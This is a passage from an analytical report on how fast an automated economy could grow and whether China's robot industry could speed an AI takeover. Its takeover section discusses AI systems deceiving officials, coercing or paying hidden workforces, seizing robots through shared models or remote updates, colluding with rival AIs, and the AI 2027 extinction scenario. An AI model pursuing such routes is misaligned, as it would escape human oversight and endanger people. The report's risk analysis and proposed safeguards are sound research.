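Slow robots could do more damage by holding up other equipment. If the machines in the example had to wait for robots working at half speed, each machine would produce half as much and the economy would take 3.2 years to double, longer than if robots cost ten times as much. Companies could avoid this by putting two robots on one machine, but there isn't always room. Speed and reliability may therefore matter more to industrial growth than the low prices Chinese robots are known for.

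### The first doubling takes longer

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries, which no country has. The United States produces a lot of consumer goods and services but not much machinery or metal. Binder therefore modelled the shift from today's economy, using 71 broader industries. He finds that electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

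Output of machinery and metals can double within months because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Power output grows much more slowly because the industry is already large, which leaves less spare output elsewhere to divert into it, and because power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar of electricity they sell. Since everything else needs energy, energy output is a reasonable measure of how far the whole economy has expanded.

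The model keeps people's consumption at or above today's level. With factories running around the clock and no construction delays, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. With a half-year construction delay and half of all output reinvested, doubling takes 4.3 years. Most plausible combinations of these assumptions give a doubling time of four to five years. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machines and buildings are already expanding as fast as they physically can.

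Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most. People are still using most of them, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

Investors wouldn't have to commit very much at the start. In a simpler version of the model, they put 13% of GDP into a separate automated economy that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1% of GDP, output still doubles in about twelve years because the automated economy's growth compounds.

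In the version without construction delays, the robot fleet passes 20 million around the fourth year, roughly what Denain and Rivière estimate parts makers could support. Energy output has roughly quadrupled by then. Binder concludes that making robots is a minor constraint compared with producing energy and raw materials, because automating manufacturing doesn't take very many robots. A country that already had millions of robots when they became capable would save some time at first but would still have to build power stations.

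The four to five years start once machines can do all the work. The shift could be faster if companies had built many data centres and automated factories by then. It would be slower if investors hesitated or the first robot construction crews had a lot to learn.

### Construction delays and materials

Construction time would slow growth because a half-finished factory produces nothing, and the delay matters more when the rest of the economy doubles every year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates this effect for factories that run around the clock. The doubling time rises from 0.88 years to 1.0 if materials sit in unfinished buildings for six months on average, and to 1.4 if they sit for two years.

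Materials wait, on average, about half the construction time before the factory opens, because builders install the last of them just before opening. An average wait of two years therefore implies that a project takes about four years. Most factories take one or two years to build today, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build one in three to six months.

Power projects in the United States are much slower than that. Manufacturing Dive reports that connecting to the grid takes three to seven years and that transformers have lead times of several years. A large transformer takes only about three months to make, and the rest of the wait is a queue. More transformer factories, which the model allows for, would shorten that queue but would not speed up slow permits.

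Most metals look like a minor problem. Mining is about 1% of output, so it can become much more expensive without slowing the economy much. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment for each tonne, the doubling time would rise by only about two weeks.

Copper is the bulk metal most likely to run short. The ore that miners dug in 1900 contained about 2% copper, and today's contains about 0.5%. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with only about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock and takes at least a hundred times as much energy to extract. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper they use with aluminium, which conducts less well but is extremely abundant.

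A more specific problem for robots is dysprosium, a rare earth that lets the magnets in their motors work at high temperatures. It makes up a small share of rare-earth ore, so getting much more of it means processing huge amounts of unwanted material. Binder treats this as a cost rather than a limit. Magnets without rare earths exist but store only about a tenth as much energy.

Oil is a harder limit. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building enough factories and equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the rest. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them would severely damage the climate. At the power costs projected for 2030, an economy running entirely on nuclear power would double every 1.4 years, and one running on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would double every 1.5 years. The solar figure is optimistic, since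 four hours of storage won't power a factory through the night.

The table adds these limits one at a time. The doubling times come from Binder's growth rates.

| What the calculation includes | Today's working hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
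| Plus consumption of part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Consumption slows growth more than any of the physical limits. How much people would consume depends on their choices, and Binder's figure comes from a standard economic model of saving that may not fit such unusual conditions.

### The dispute over chips

AI needs chips to replace office workers and to control robots. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, argues that even with AGI and capable humanoids, advanced chip output would grow by at most about 18% a year over the next two or three years, up from 14%. At that rate, output would take more than four years to double.

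The engineer points out that advanced chip plants are already automated except for repairs and maintenance, so humanoids would add little. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and each machine takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. A silicon wafer can spend months going through thousands of steps, and a new process needs one or two years of trial production because nobody can fully predict how the steps will interact.

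These delays are real, but they limit how soon output can grow more than how large it can become. Even if each wafer takes three months, a company with twice as many plants can make twice as many wafers. The estimate mainly covers robots working as technicians in existing plants, while in Binder's economy they would also be building new factories for ASML's suppliers. The engineer describes the 20–30% increase in the growth rate as ultimately a guess.

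In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt instead expect shortages of skilled people to restrict chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they still think a significant expansion is plausible. The Samsung engineer thinks companies could train technicians fairly quickly. If Negele and colleagues are right, AGI would help a lot, because it could supply much of the missing expertise.

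In replies to readers, Binder doubted that chips would be the bottleneck, because they are a small share of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs and a larger industry can make up for long lead times. But he said he hadn't investigated this in detail, and that the problem could be hidden inside one of his broader industry categories.

Industrial growth would depend heavily on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder uses an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, with a plausible range that spans a factor of 10,000. At the central value, a server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers, so replacing 100 million workers would take about 6 million chips. If each worker took a thousand times as much computing, it would take about 6 billion. Binder accepts that this would slow growth considerably, though he expects the cost to fall quickly. Chips are the weakest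 part of his case, because more money couldn't quickly create a second company like ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips.

### Two simpler estimates

Davidson and Hadshar also arrived at a doubling time of about a year, in two ways. Their first estimate, in Forethought's 2025 paper, starts with American manufacturers, which in 2022 used about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings to add $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value took the form of new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make the equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

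The second estimate starts from a robot's earnings. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive an hour would earn $240,000 a year, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months.

The paper then adjusts its estimate, because a robot's payback time understates how long it would take to double the number of robots. A robot's price today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, since the factory will make robots for years. Doubling the number of robots in months would require paying for a whole new factory right away. This raises the estimate to one or two years, though using AI for the design and office work in robot manufacturing could bring it back to about one. The paper gives this method less weight and concludes elsewhere that the first doublings would probably take a few years each.

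The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. That method is a simpler version of Binder's own and leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that his tables include. The second method is more independent but relies on several large guesses.

The two analyses differ most in what happens next. Binder's main calculation keeps technology fixed, while Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. For the economy as a whole, it takes about three doublings. A robot that costs half as much to make takes half as long to reproduce, so Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

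Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The world would have 512 times as many robots after just over five years, compared with nine years if every doubling took a year. Davidson and Hadshar think doublings could eventually take days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days.

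The learning curve is plausible for robots but less so for the rest of industry. Cheaper robots wouldn't speed growth much if power stations still cost the same, for the same reason that free robots barely change Binder's result. Binder also considers a more modest improvement, in which companies use existing technology but redesign production for cheap labour and drop the offices, driver's cabs and other things only human workers need. His central estimate for that case is a doubling time of four to eight months.

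### Tasks that stay manual

The most developed argument for slow growth is in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). They treat production as a chain of tasks in which more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. The tasks that machines can't do are then weak links that hold back the whole economy, however good machines become at the rest.

Their formula for the gain from automating some tasks with unlimited productivity is:

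output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the automated tasks' share of total costs, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which means tasks do not substitute easily for one another. If AI did all cognitive work, which they estimate is about a third of the economy, output would rise by only about 18%.

That result describes highly capable software without capable robots, so it supports the idea that the physical world is the bottleneck. It doesn't contradict Binder, who assumes that robots do the physical work too. The formula and Binder's estimate differ when a few tasks stay manual. If people still do one task in 20, the formula gives an economy about 3.6 times as large, while Binder thinks production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

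The difference comes from what the displaced workers do. Jones and Tonetti's formula holds the output of manual tasks constant, while Binder assumes that all the displaced workers move into those tasks, so that 20 people work on them for every one who did before. If the formula included the same shift, its result would be 20 times as large, or about 72-fold. That is higher than Binder's figure because he assumes no substitution between tasks.

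Binder's argument is stronger in principle, since 95% of workers wouldn't stay idle while the remaining jobs paid enormous wages. But an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, and some of the work would be in remote places or need years of experience. Shulman's idea of having AI guide untrained workers through a headset would help with the lack of skills.

Industrial growth also depends on which tasks stay manual. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten class, caring for a confused patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring has much to do with industry. If people kept all the caring jobs, those services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but the output of steel and machinery could still double every year.

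Jones and Tonetti also simulate future economic growth. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite in the model before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Both simulations assume that the economy invests a fifth of its output.

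These simulations depend on how quickly automation happened in the past, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast, most of the historical advantage they find for machines disappears. They agree with Binder that growth would explode once machines could do everything, but they expect the last tasks to take decades to automate, while Binder's timeline starts after those tasks have been automated.

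### Regulation and demand

Governments could forbid much of this growth, but Binder argues that the factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be very profitable. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 podcast interview with him, adds that competition makes restraint hard to sustain and that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

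Competition is a good reason to doubt that every country would restrict robots forever, but it is weaker evidence that growth would be fast in any particular country. If output could double in a year, a three-year wait for a permit would mean missing three doublings. A country that allowed robots would still need chips and machinery from other countries, which might refuse to sell them.

The other common objection is that demand would limit growth, because people can only use so many cars. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings, without counting any new products. In the early years, most of the output would be machines for making more machines, and investors would bid against everyone else for steel and construction crews. He expects the prices of physical goods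 to rise at first.

This reply works for the first several doublings as long as people can afford the goods. If robots took most jobs, many people would have no wages to spend, and demand would depend on who owned the machines and how governments shared the proceeds. Military competition could keep factories busy regardless. By Binder's estimate, an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months, and the supply of consumer goods would double with it, so growth doesn't require people to go without.

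In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post about the interview, Grilo (2026) objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because Binder himself says that predictions of slow growth are really predictions that full automation won't happen, and his tables can't show whether it will.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. Binder's slowest case, which assumes today's working hours and a large share of output going to consumption, gives growth of about 26%, and nearly all the others are well above the threshold. The review gives about even odds that widespread automation will bring explosive growth by the end of the century, but warns against high confidence because the forecast applies economic models far outside the conditions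 in which anyone has tested them.

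## Would plentiful robots make an AI takeover easier?

Plentiful robots would make it easier for AI systems to keep control of the world and survive without people. AI may not need robots to gain control, because it could pay, persuade or threaten people to do the physical work. China's current robots do little to reduce AI's dependence on human workers, since they handle only a small part of the work that keeps chips and power stations running.

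### Human dependence as a safeguard

An AI that killed everyone while it still relied on human work would soon lose its electricity, chips and repairs. An AI trying to keep running would therefore have a strong reason to keep its workers alive. The workers would also have some power over it, because they could stop work or switch machines off.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, counts this dependence among the main obstacles to extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes a project that examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change as ways AI might kill everyone. His team concluded that AI would need four things:

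- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could cause it
- the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without human support

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves. To reach them, AI would have to keep operating after society had collapsed. Capable robots could keep the power on and reach these communities.

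Dependence on people restrains an AI only if it plans ahead and wants to go on existing. An AI that misjudged how much it relied on people, or didn't care what happened to it afterwards, could still do enormous harm. Dependence also gives an AI a reason to protect only as many people as it needs. In her debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, which is probably less than 1% of humanity.

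Cotra wants researchers to measure how many human workers an AI would need and to track that number over time. An AI that needed a million workers would have to keep as many people cooperating as live in a large city. If it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, it might manage with people it had coerced or who had joined it willingly. Robots would therefore weaken the safeguard of needing human cooperation long before they replaced all the workers.

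### When AI could do without people

Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could maintain and expand itself with no human work. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that AI systems might grow for a while by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that they would need more physical industry, and they might also have to cope with pollution from their factories and rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

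Whether AI could survive without people depends partly on how many robots are already in place, not just on whether it is clever enough to run a power station. If people still ran the stations and then died, AI might not be able to build and deploy robots before the grid failed. A country that makes robots in bulk could therefore bring AI self-sufficiency closer.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also describes three stages that an industry might pass through. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without human help, however slowly. At "parity", losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows the computer down. If all the industries that make and power AI reached adequacy, AI would be barely self-sufficient.

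She expects AI to master AI research first, and by then to need much less data to learn new skills. Reaching adequacy in production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough machines for it to operate. If she is right, the supply of robots would be one of the last obstacles, and China's factories would help overcome it sooner.

Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about the date:

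| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible date | Within 5 years | About 20 years away |
| More likely than not | Within 10 years | In about 50 years |
| Chance that it never happens | No figure | 10–20% |

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world have usually taken longer to spread than he expected. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch across a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects a mixture of repair costs, human upkeep and thin profits has slowed their spread.

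Humanoids would face harder versions of the same problems. A human body can work for 10 to 30 years in a wide range of conditions and heals when it is cut, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Lee thinks technology based on steel and plastic may never match some of these qualities, just as no aircraft can land on a branch like a bird.

Cotra expects stronger commercial pressure in the AI industry than in lunch delivery. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay the industry's use of AI by more than a couple of years once AI can do the work. AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that were slow to automate.

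Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the incentive to automate may be weaker further up the supply chain. Automating a chip plant could be very profitable, but the plant relies on thousands of components whose makers have less to gain. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would reach those businesses too, just as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time.

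Lee's dates look too late if AI takes over most research within a few years, because Starship's history only shows what human engineers achieve in a business with modest profits. But Cotra's answer to Collier depends on general-purpose robots arriving soon. Without them, AI could depend on people to do the remaining jobs for a long time. If the chain contained a thousand kinds of essential job and machines could do 99% of them, people would still have to do ten.

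AI might also be able to take over without the kind of robots China makes. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI could direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently smart AI would probably find a route like this, but thinks developing it could take decades.

Lee also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. He thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned equipment with bigger knobs. World humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, by TechNode's count. This is only weak evidence against him so far, because he also wants to see robots become cheaper to repair, and most buyers still don't use them for ordinary work.

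### Taking control without robots

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that Vermeer's team asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI could similarly show its strength and disable resistance, or manipulate people's beliefs so that they never resisted. It could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including building robots.

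The Rotterdam example shows that an attacker may need to kill very few people. But Germany had an army to occupy the Netherlands afterwards. An AI would also need people or robots to guard buildings, enforce orders and repair machines.

An AI could also hire people, and the Observatory suggests it might steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges to pay them. Cotra thinks AI could manipulate or coerce people into building what it needed to be self-sufficient, perhaps in secret. In a 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo described a more open approach, in which the owners of a superintelligent AI pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. The AI would coach them through their phones, much as in Shulman's scenario.

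Lee agrees that AI could run a society this way, using people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, but a lot would depend on what they knew. Workers would have good reason to walk out if they realised that a hostile AI ran the plant, but not if they seemed to have well-paid jobs at a normal company. Even workers who knew might find it hard to stop work together if each risked losing pay or being punished.

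AI could develop most of the abilities it still lacks for a takeover without more robots. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

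Robots would matter more after a takeover than during one. Human workers can change their minds, organise or sabotage equipment, so an AI that had used people to gain power would want to replace them as soon as it could.

### Could AI-directed workers raise output tenfold?

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold comes from multiplying three factors in their Forethought paper.

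| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average; US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | A guess about how many office workers would switch |

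The product is 12, which they round to about 10. They call the paper a "rough research note" and say they are uncertain how large the gains would be.

The evidence for this estimate is thin. It shows how much workers and firms differ today, but the estimate assumes that AI could close those gaps. Some labourers earn $26 an hour because they live in an expensive city or do dangerous work, not because they have skills that coaching could teach others. Leading firms may have better machines or products, which coaching through an earpiece can't supply. If they also employ better workers, multiplying the first two factors counts part of that advantage twice.

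More modest assumptions give a much smaller increase. If coaching made workers 1.5 times as productive, better organisation raised productivity by another factor of 1.5, and the manual workforce grew by a third, output would triple. AI could do better than Davidson and Hadshar assume, since it might find methods that no firm uses today. But tenfold output would require far more energy and materials, and Binder's model suggests that even a fully automated economy would need four to five years to double its energy supply. A twofold or threefold increase seems more believable for the early years.

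China would gain a lot at this stage from even modest improvements in worker productivity. Raising the output of its 105 million manufacturing employees by 1% would add about seven times as much labour as 100,000 humanoids running 6,000 hours a year at half a person's speed. Doubling their output would add as much labour as 70 million such robots, without the need to make gearboxes for them.

The gain would be smaller on production lines where machines set the pace, because a faster worker would only wait longer for the next part. Rich countries might benefit more from retraining office workers, who make up a larger share of their workforces. Even so, helping people already in Chinese factories work better looks like a quicker way to increase physical labour than building humanoids. In an optimistic forecast by the bank Barclays, reported in eWeek's *China’s ‘Decade of the Robot’ Could Bring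 24M Humanoids by 2035*, humanoids would equal nearly 4% of China's labour force, so people would still do most of the physical work.

Guiding those workers would also help AI replace them, because the cameras that let AI give advice would record how each job is done. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Chinese provinces are funding local companies whose AI systems learn from workers on factory floors. The recordings could capture some of the unwritten knowledge that Lee expects AI to lack, and a larger workforce would provide more of it.

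An AI that directed millions of human workers would depend heavily on them, which would give them power over it, but they might not be able to use that power. If each worker received one instruction at a time, few of them would need to know what the whole factory was for. People who no longer understood the production process would also find it harder to run it themselves if they turned the AI off.

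### How much of the chain present robots cover

To sustain itself, AI would need far more than robots that assemble other robots. The last column is a rough judgement based on what robots do in factories and trials today.

| Part of the chain | Work involved | What present robots cover |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Digging and processing ore, and repairing equipment at remote sites | Little without people on site |
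| Chipmaking | Running thousands of process steps and maintaining delicate machines | Most routine steps, but little maintenance |
| Power and data networks | Climbing poles, working in crawl spaces, replacing damaged lines | Almost nothing |
| Spare parts | Making many different parts, often in small numbers | Repetitive machining and welding, after people set up the equipment |
| Transport | Moving, loading and unloading goods | Much of the movement inside warehouses |
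| Assembly | Putting together machines and robots | Many repeated steps, but rarely a whole production flow |
| Robot repair | Finding faults and replacing joints or hands | Very little |

Today's robots are best at routine production and worst at repairs. If people disappeared, AI would need those repairs to keep running. Even a chip plant that runs most of its steps automatically can stop when a pump fails.

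IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* predicts that AI will be widely used in traditional industrial robots over the next five to ten years, but that humanoids won't become universal factory helpers in the near or medium term. Progress would be faster if AI took over robotics research, though it seems plausible that traditional robots would still benefit first. Better control of fixed arms would help with making parts and assembling products, but repairing a broken power line would still require something that could travel to it and climb.

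If robots could do all these jobs, making enough of them would probably take years rather than decades. Suppose sustaining AI takes 10 to 30 million workers, which is one reading of Cotra's guess. Roughly 7 to 20 million humanoids could replace them if each worked at half a person's speed for 6,000 hours a year. Denain and Rivière find output of 5 to 10 million a year plausible three years after a surge in demand. At that rate, producing the fleet would take one to four more years. If each robot lasted five years, replacing worn-out ones would then take up to 4 million new robots a year.

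China's scale would help most in that situation. Its factories could supply the robots sooner, and because its suppliers are close together, an AI would need robots in fewer places. But China doesn't contain the whole supply chain, which also includes copper mines in Chile and ASML's chipmaking machines. An AI that controlled every robot in China would still depend on people abroad for many of the things it used.

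### Who would command the robots

Plentiful robots would help an AI system take over only if it could give them instructions. Control of China's robots is split among many humanoid makers with different designs and a great many manufacturers that own industrial robots. An AI that tried to seize them all would have to break into many different systems, and someone might notice before it had finished.

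Robots from different makers may come to run similar software. Physical Intelligence has already shown that a single foundation model can control several kinds of robot. MERICS describes a possible division of labour in which China supplies many of the robots while Nvidia, the American chip company, supplies foundation models and simulation software. If many makers relied on the same few models, a fault or hidden aim in one model could affect robots from dozens of companies.

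Remote updates carry a similar risk, because whoever controls them can change how the robots behave. So 100,000 robots from one company could be easier to take over than 10,000 from fifty companies with different software.

AI might gain control of robots without breaking into anything, because owners could hand it over willingly if AI scheduled the work, found faults and moved the robots better than their staff did. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that one to five companies might each run up to three leading AIs in a million copies. In effect, about ten AIs would then make almost all the decisions, however many people legally owned the machines. Using several AIs would provide some protection if they had different aims and reported one another, but much less if they cooperated.

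Owners could keep control more divided by using models from several developers and testing updates on a few robots before installing them everywhere. They could also keep a way to shut robots down that didn't depend on the AI. These precautions cost money and take time, so companies racing to expand would be tempted to skip them.

### Robots and China in takeover scenarios

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, describes in detail how AI might move from software to robots. It has two endings. In the one where the United States and China keep racing, events unfold as follows:

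| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| End of 2027 | An American AI called Agent-5 advises senior officials, and people lose their last plausible chance of control |
| 2028 | Both countries open special economic zones, where AI directs workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses; by December the zones make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange for a joint successor that serves their own aims |
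| 2030 | With a vast robot economy in place, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt the survivors |

People lose control about a year before robots become plentiful. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in 2027 but decides that people might still switch it off, so it gains authority through good advice, lobbying and political favours instead. The killing starts only after robots make AI independent of human workers. This sequence fits Cotra's argument about self-sufficiency.

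*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as factory construction time. In the scenario, slow factory construction would delay the robot economy but wouldn't prevent AI from becoming superintelligent first.

In this ending, China matters mainly as a rival. Each government fears the other, so it waives regulations and gives AI more military power, and the Chinese AI then conspires with the American one. China's existing lead in making robots plays little part. The scenario reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, after one year. That is slightly above the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible after three years of human-run expansion. AI would have to speed up the expansion about threefold, which is within Todd's guess of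 2 to 10 times. The scenario's robots also include types other than humanoids, some of which may be easier to make.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, another scenario, gives Chinese manufacturing more weight. By 2028–2030, China leads the United States fivefold in energy, talent and robots, but trails it fivefold in capital and computing power. The AI takeover comes in the branch where the United States, which has fewer robots, wins the race but loses control of its AI systems. In the other branch, China wins and keeps control of its own.

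So far, events have moved more slowly than *AI 2027* described. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as expected. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In the scenario, AI becomes better than any human at AI research more than a year before that. If the later steps slipped by the same amount, the zones would be making a million robots a month in early 2030. AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again in August, in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

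AI Futures Project has since written about what governments should do. In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the deal also covers robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the proposal to confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and let the production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. The American limit in 2032 would be 80 million robots, and each would need a permit costing around $200,000.

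The reviewer expects the robot limit to slow economic growth significantly and considers it the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The reviewer also thinks permits would cost more than $200,000, which seems right. At that price, a $30,000 robot replacing labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in about 7,700 hours, or less than a year of running day and night. The limit looks loose compared with Epoch's figures, since the world would need eight years to make 80 million humanoids at 10 million a year.

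Even this cautious plan largely gives up human labour as a safeguard. Under the plan, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, so AI and robots must be doing most of the work. People would have to rely on monitoring, openness about AI research, and progress in giving AI the right aims. According to the plan, something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

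## Which country could build a large robot fleet fastest?

China could probably build a large robot fleet faster than any other country, whether under open trade, a breakdown in trade or a war economy. It has a very wide lead over the United States acting alone. Help from Japan, Germany and South Korea would narrow that lead considerably, because they have much of the precision industry that the United States lacks.

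### Comparing the inputs

The table compares what each country has for building robots and running the industry around them. The figures are for 2025, except the number of Chinese factory employees, which comes from the 2023 census. The machine-tool shares come from *German machine tool industry leveling off* (2026), published by the German machine-tool builders' association (VDW), and the steel figures from worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). The think tank Ember calculated the electricity totals on the same basis for both countries, and Switchgear Magazine reported them. One terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

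| Input | China | United States | China ÷ US | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools, share of world output | 37% | 9% | 4 | Germany 12%, Japan 10% |
| Crude steel, million tonnes | 961 | 82 | 12 | Japan 81, South Korea 62, Germany 34 |
| Electricity use, TWh | 10,573 | 4,536 | 2.3 | – |
| Growth in electricity use, TWh | 503 (5.0%) | about 93 (2.1%) | 5 | – |
| Manufacturing employees | 105 million | about 12.7 million | 8 | Japan about 10 million |
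| Industrial robots installed | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9 | Japan 36,200 |

The American growth figure comes from applying the 2.1% rate in the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* to Ember's total. The Japanese workforce figure is Japan's robot stock divided by the IFR's density of 446 robots per 10,000 workers.

Steel and electricity would hardly limit the robot fleet itself, even in the United States. Even if they were solid steel, ten million robots weighing 80 kilograms each would use less than 1% of a year's American steel. Running them for 6,000 hours a year at 0.3 kilowatts, Todd's figure for Tesla's Optimus, would take 18 TWh, or 0.4% of American electricity use.

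Both inputs matter much more for the mines, smelters and factories where the robots would work. At 2025 growth rates, China's electricity use would double in 14 years and America's in 33. Both are much slower than the four or five years in Binder's model of a fully automated economy, but China is building power supply much faster than America. China installed 378 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025, more than the United States has in total, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). American officials expect the country's electricity demand to rise by about 75 TWh in 2026, while China's rose by that much every two months in 2025.

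China also has surplus steel, because it still makes more than half of the world's supply while its own use has fallen by 17% since 2021.

Labor would constrain the United States more than China. If factories needed as many workers per robot as Agility plans for its RoboFab plant, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 6% of America's manufacturing employees, compared with less than 1% of China's. Many of those workers would need skills that are already scarce.

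### The machines that make gearboxes

A gearbox maker that wants to double its output usually has to buy more machine tools, which cut, grind and press metal into parts. China made about €30 billion worth of them in 2025, more than three times as much as Germany. It also overtook Germany as the largest exporter.

The United States imports about half of the machine tools it uses. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) puts American production at $7.0 billion in 2025 and use at $11.4 billion. To replace all its imports, the country would have to raise output by 83%, even if demand stayed flat.

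The most serious gap for robots is in grinding machines, which give gear teeth their final shape and smooth surface. Sun found no American company confirmed to make precision grinders or grinders for small gears in volume. Imports of gear-making machines rose 77% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 10% for all machine tools. Robot makers can't account for all of that increase, since aircraft and turbines need precise gears too.

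American machine-tool builders will find it hard to catch up quickly. Orders rose by 45% in the same nine months, to $5.76 billion, but Sun says that builders are short of skilled workers, castings and imported components. Robot companies would also compete for machines with the aerospace, power, munitions and shipbuilding industries, which account for much of the increase in orders.

However, the United States doesn't mainly depend on China for high-end machines. Buyers generally get them from Japan, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, according to a distributor's analyst quoted by Sun. The United States, Germany, Japan and Italy together made 38% of the world's machine tools in 2025, slightly more than China. Japanese builders already sell mostly abroad. Seisanzai Japan reports that they received a record 1.16 trillion yen or more in foreign orders in 2025, compared with less than 450 billion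 in domestic orders.

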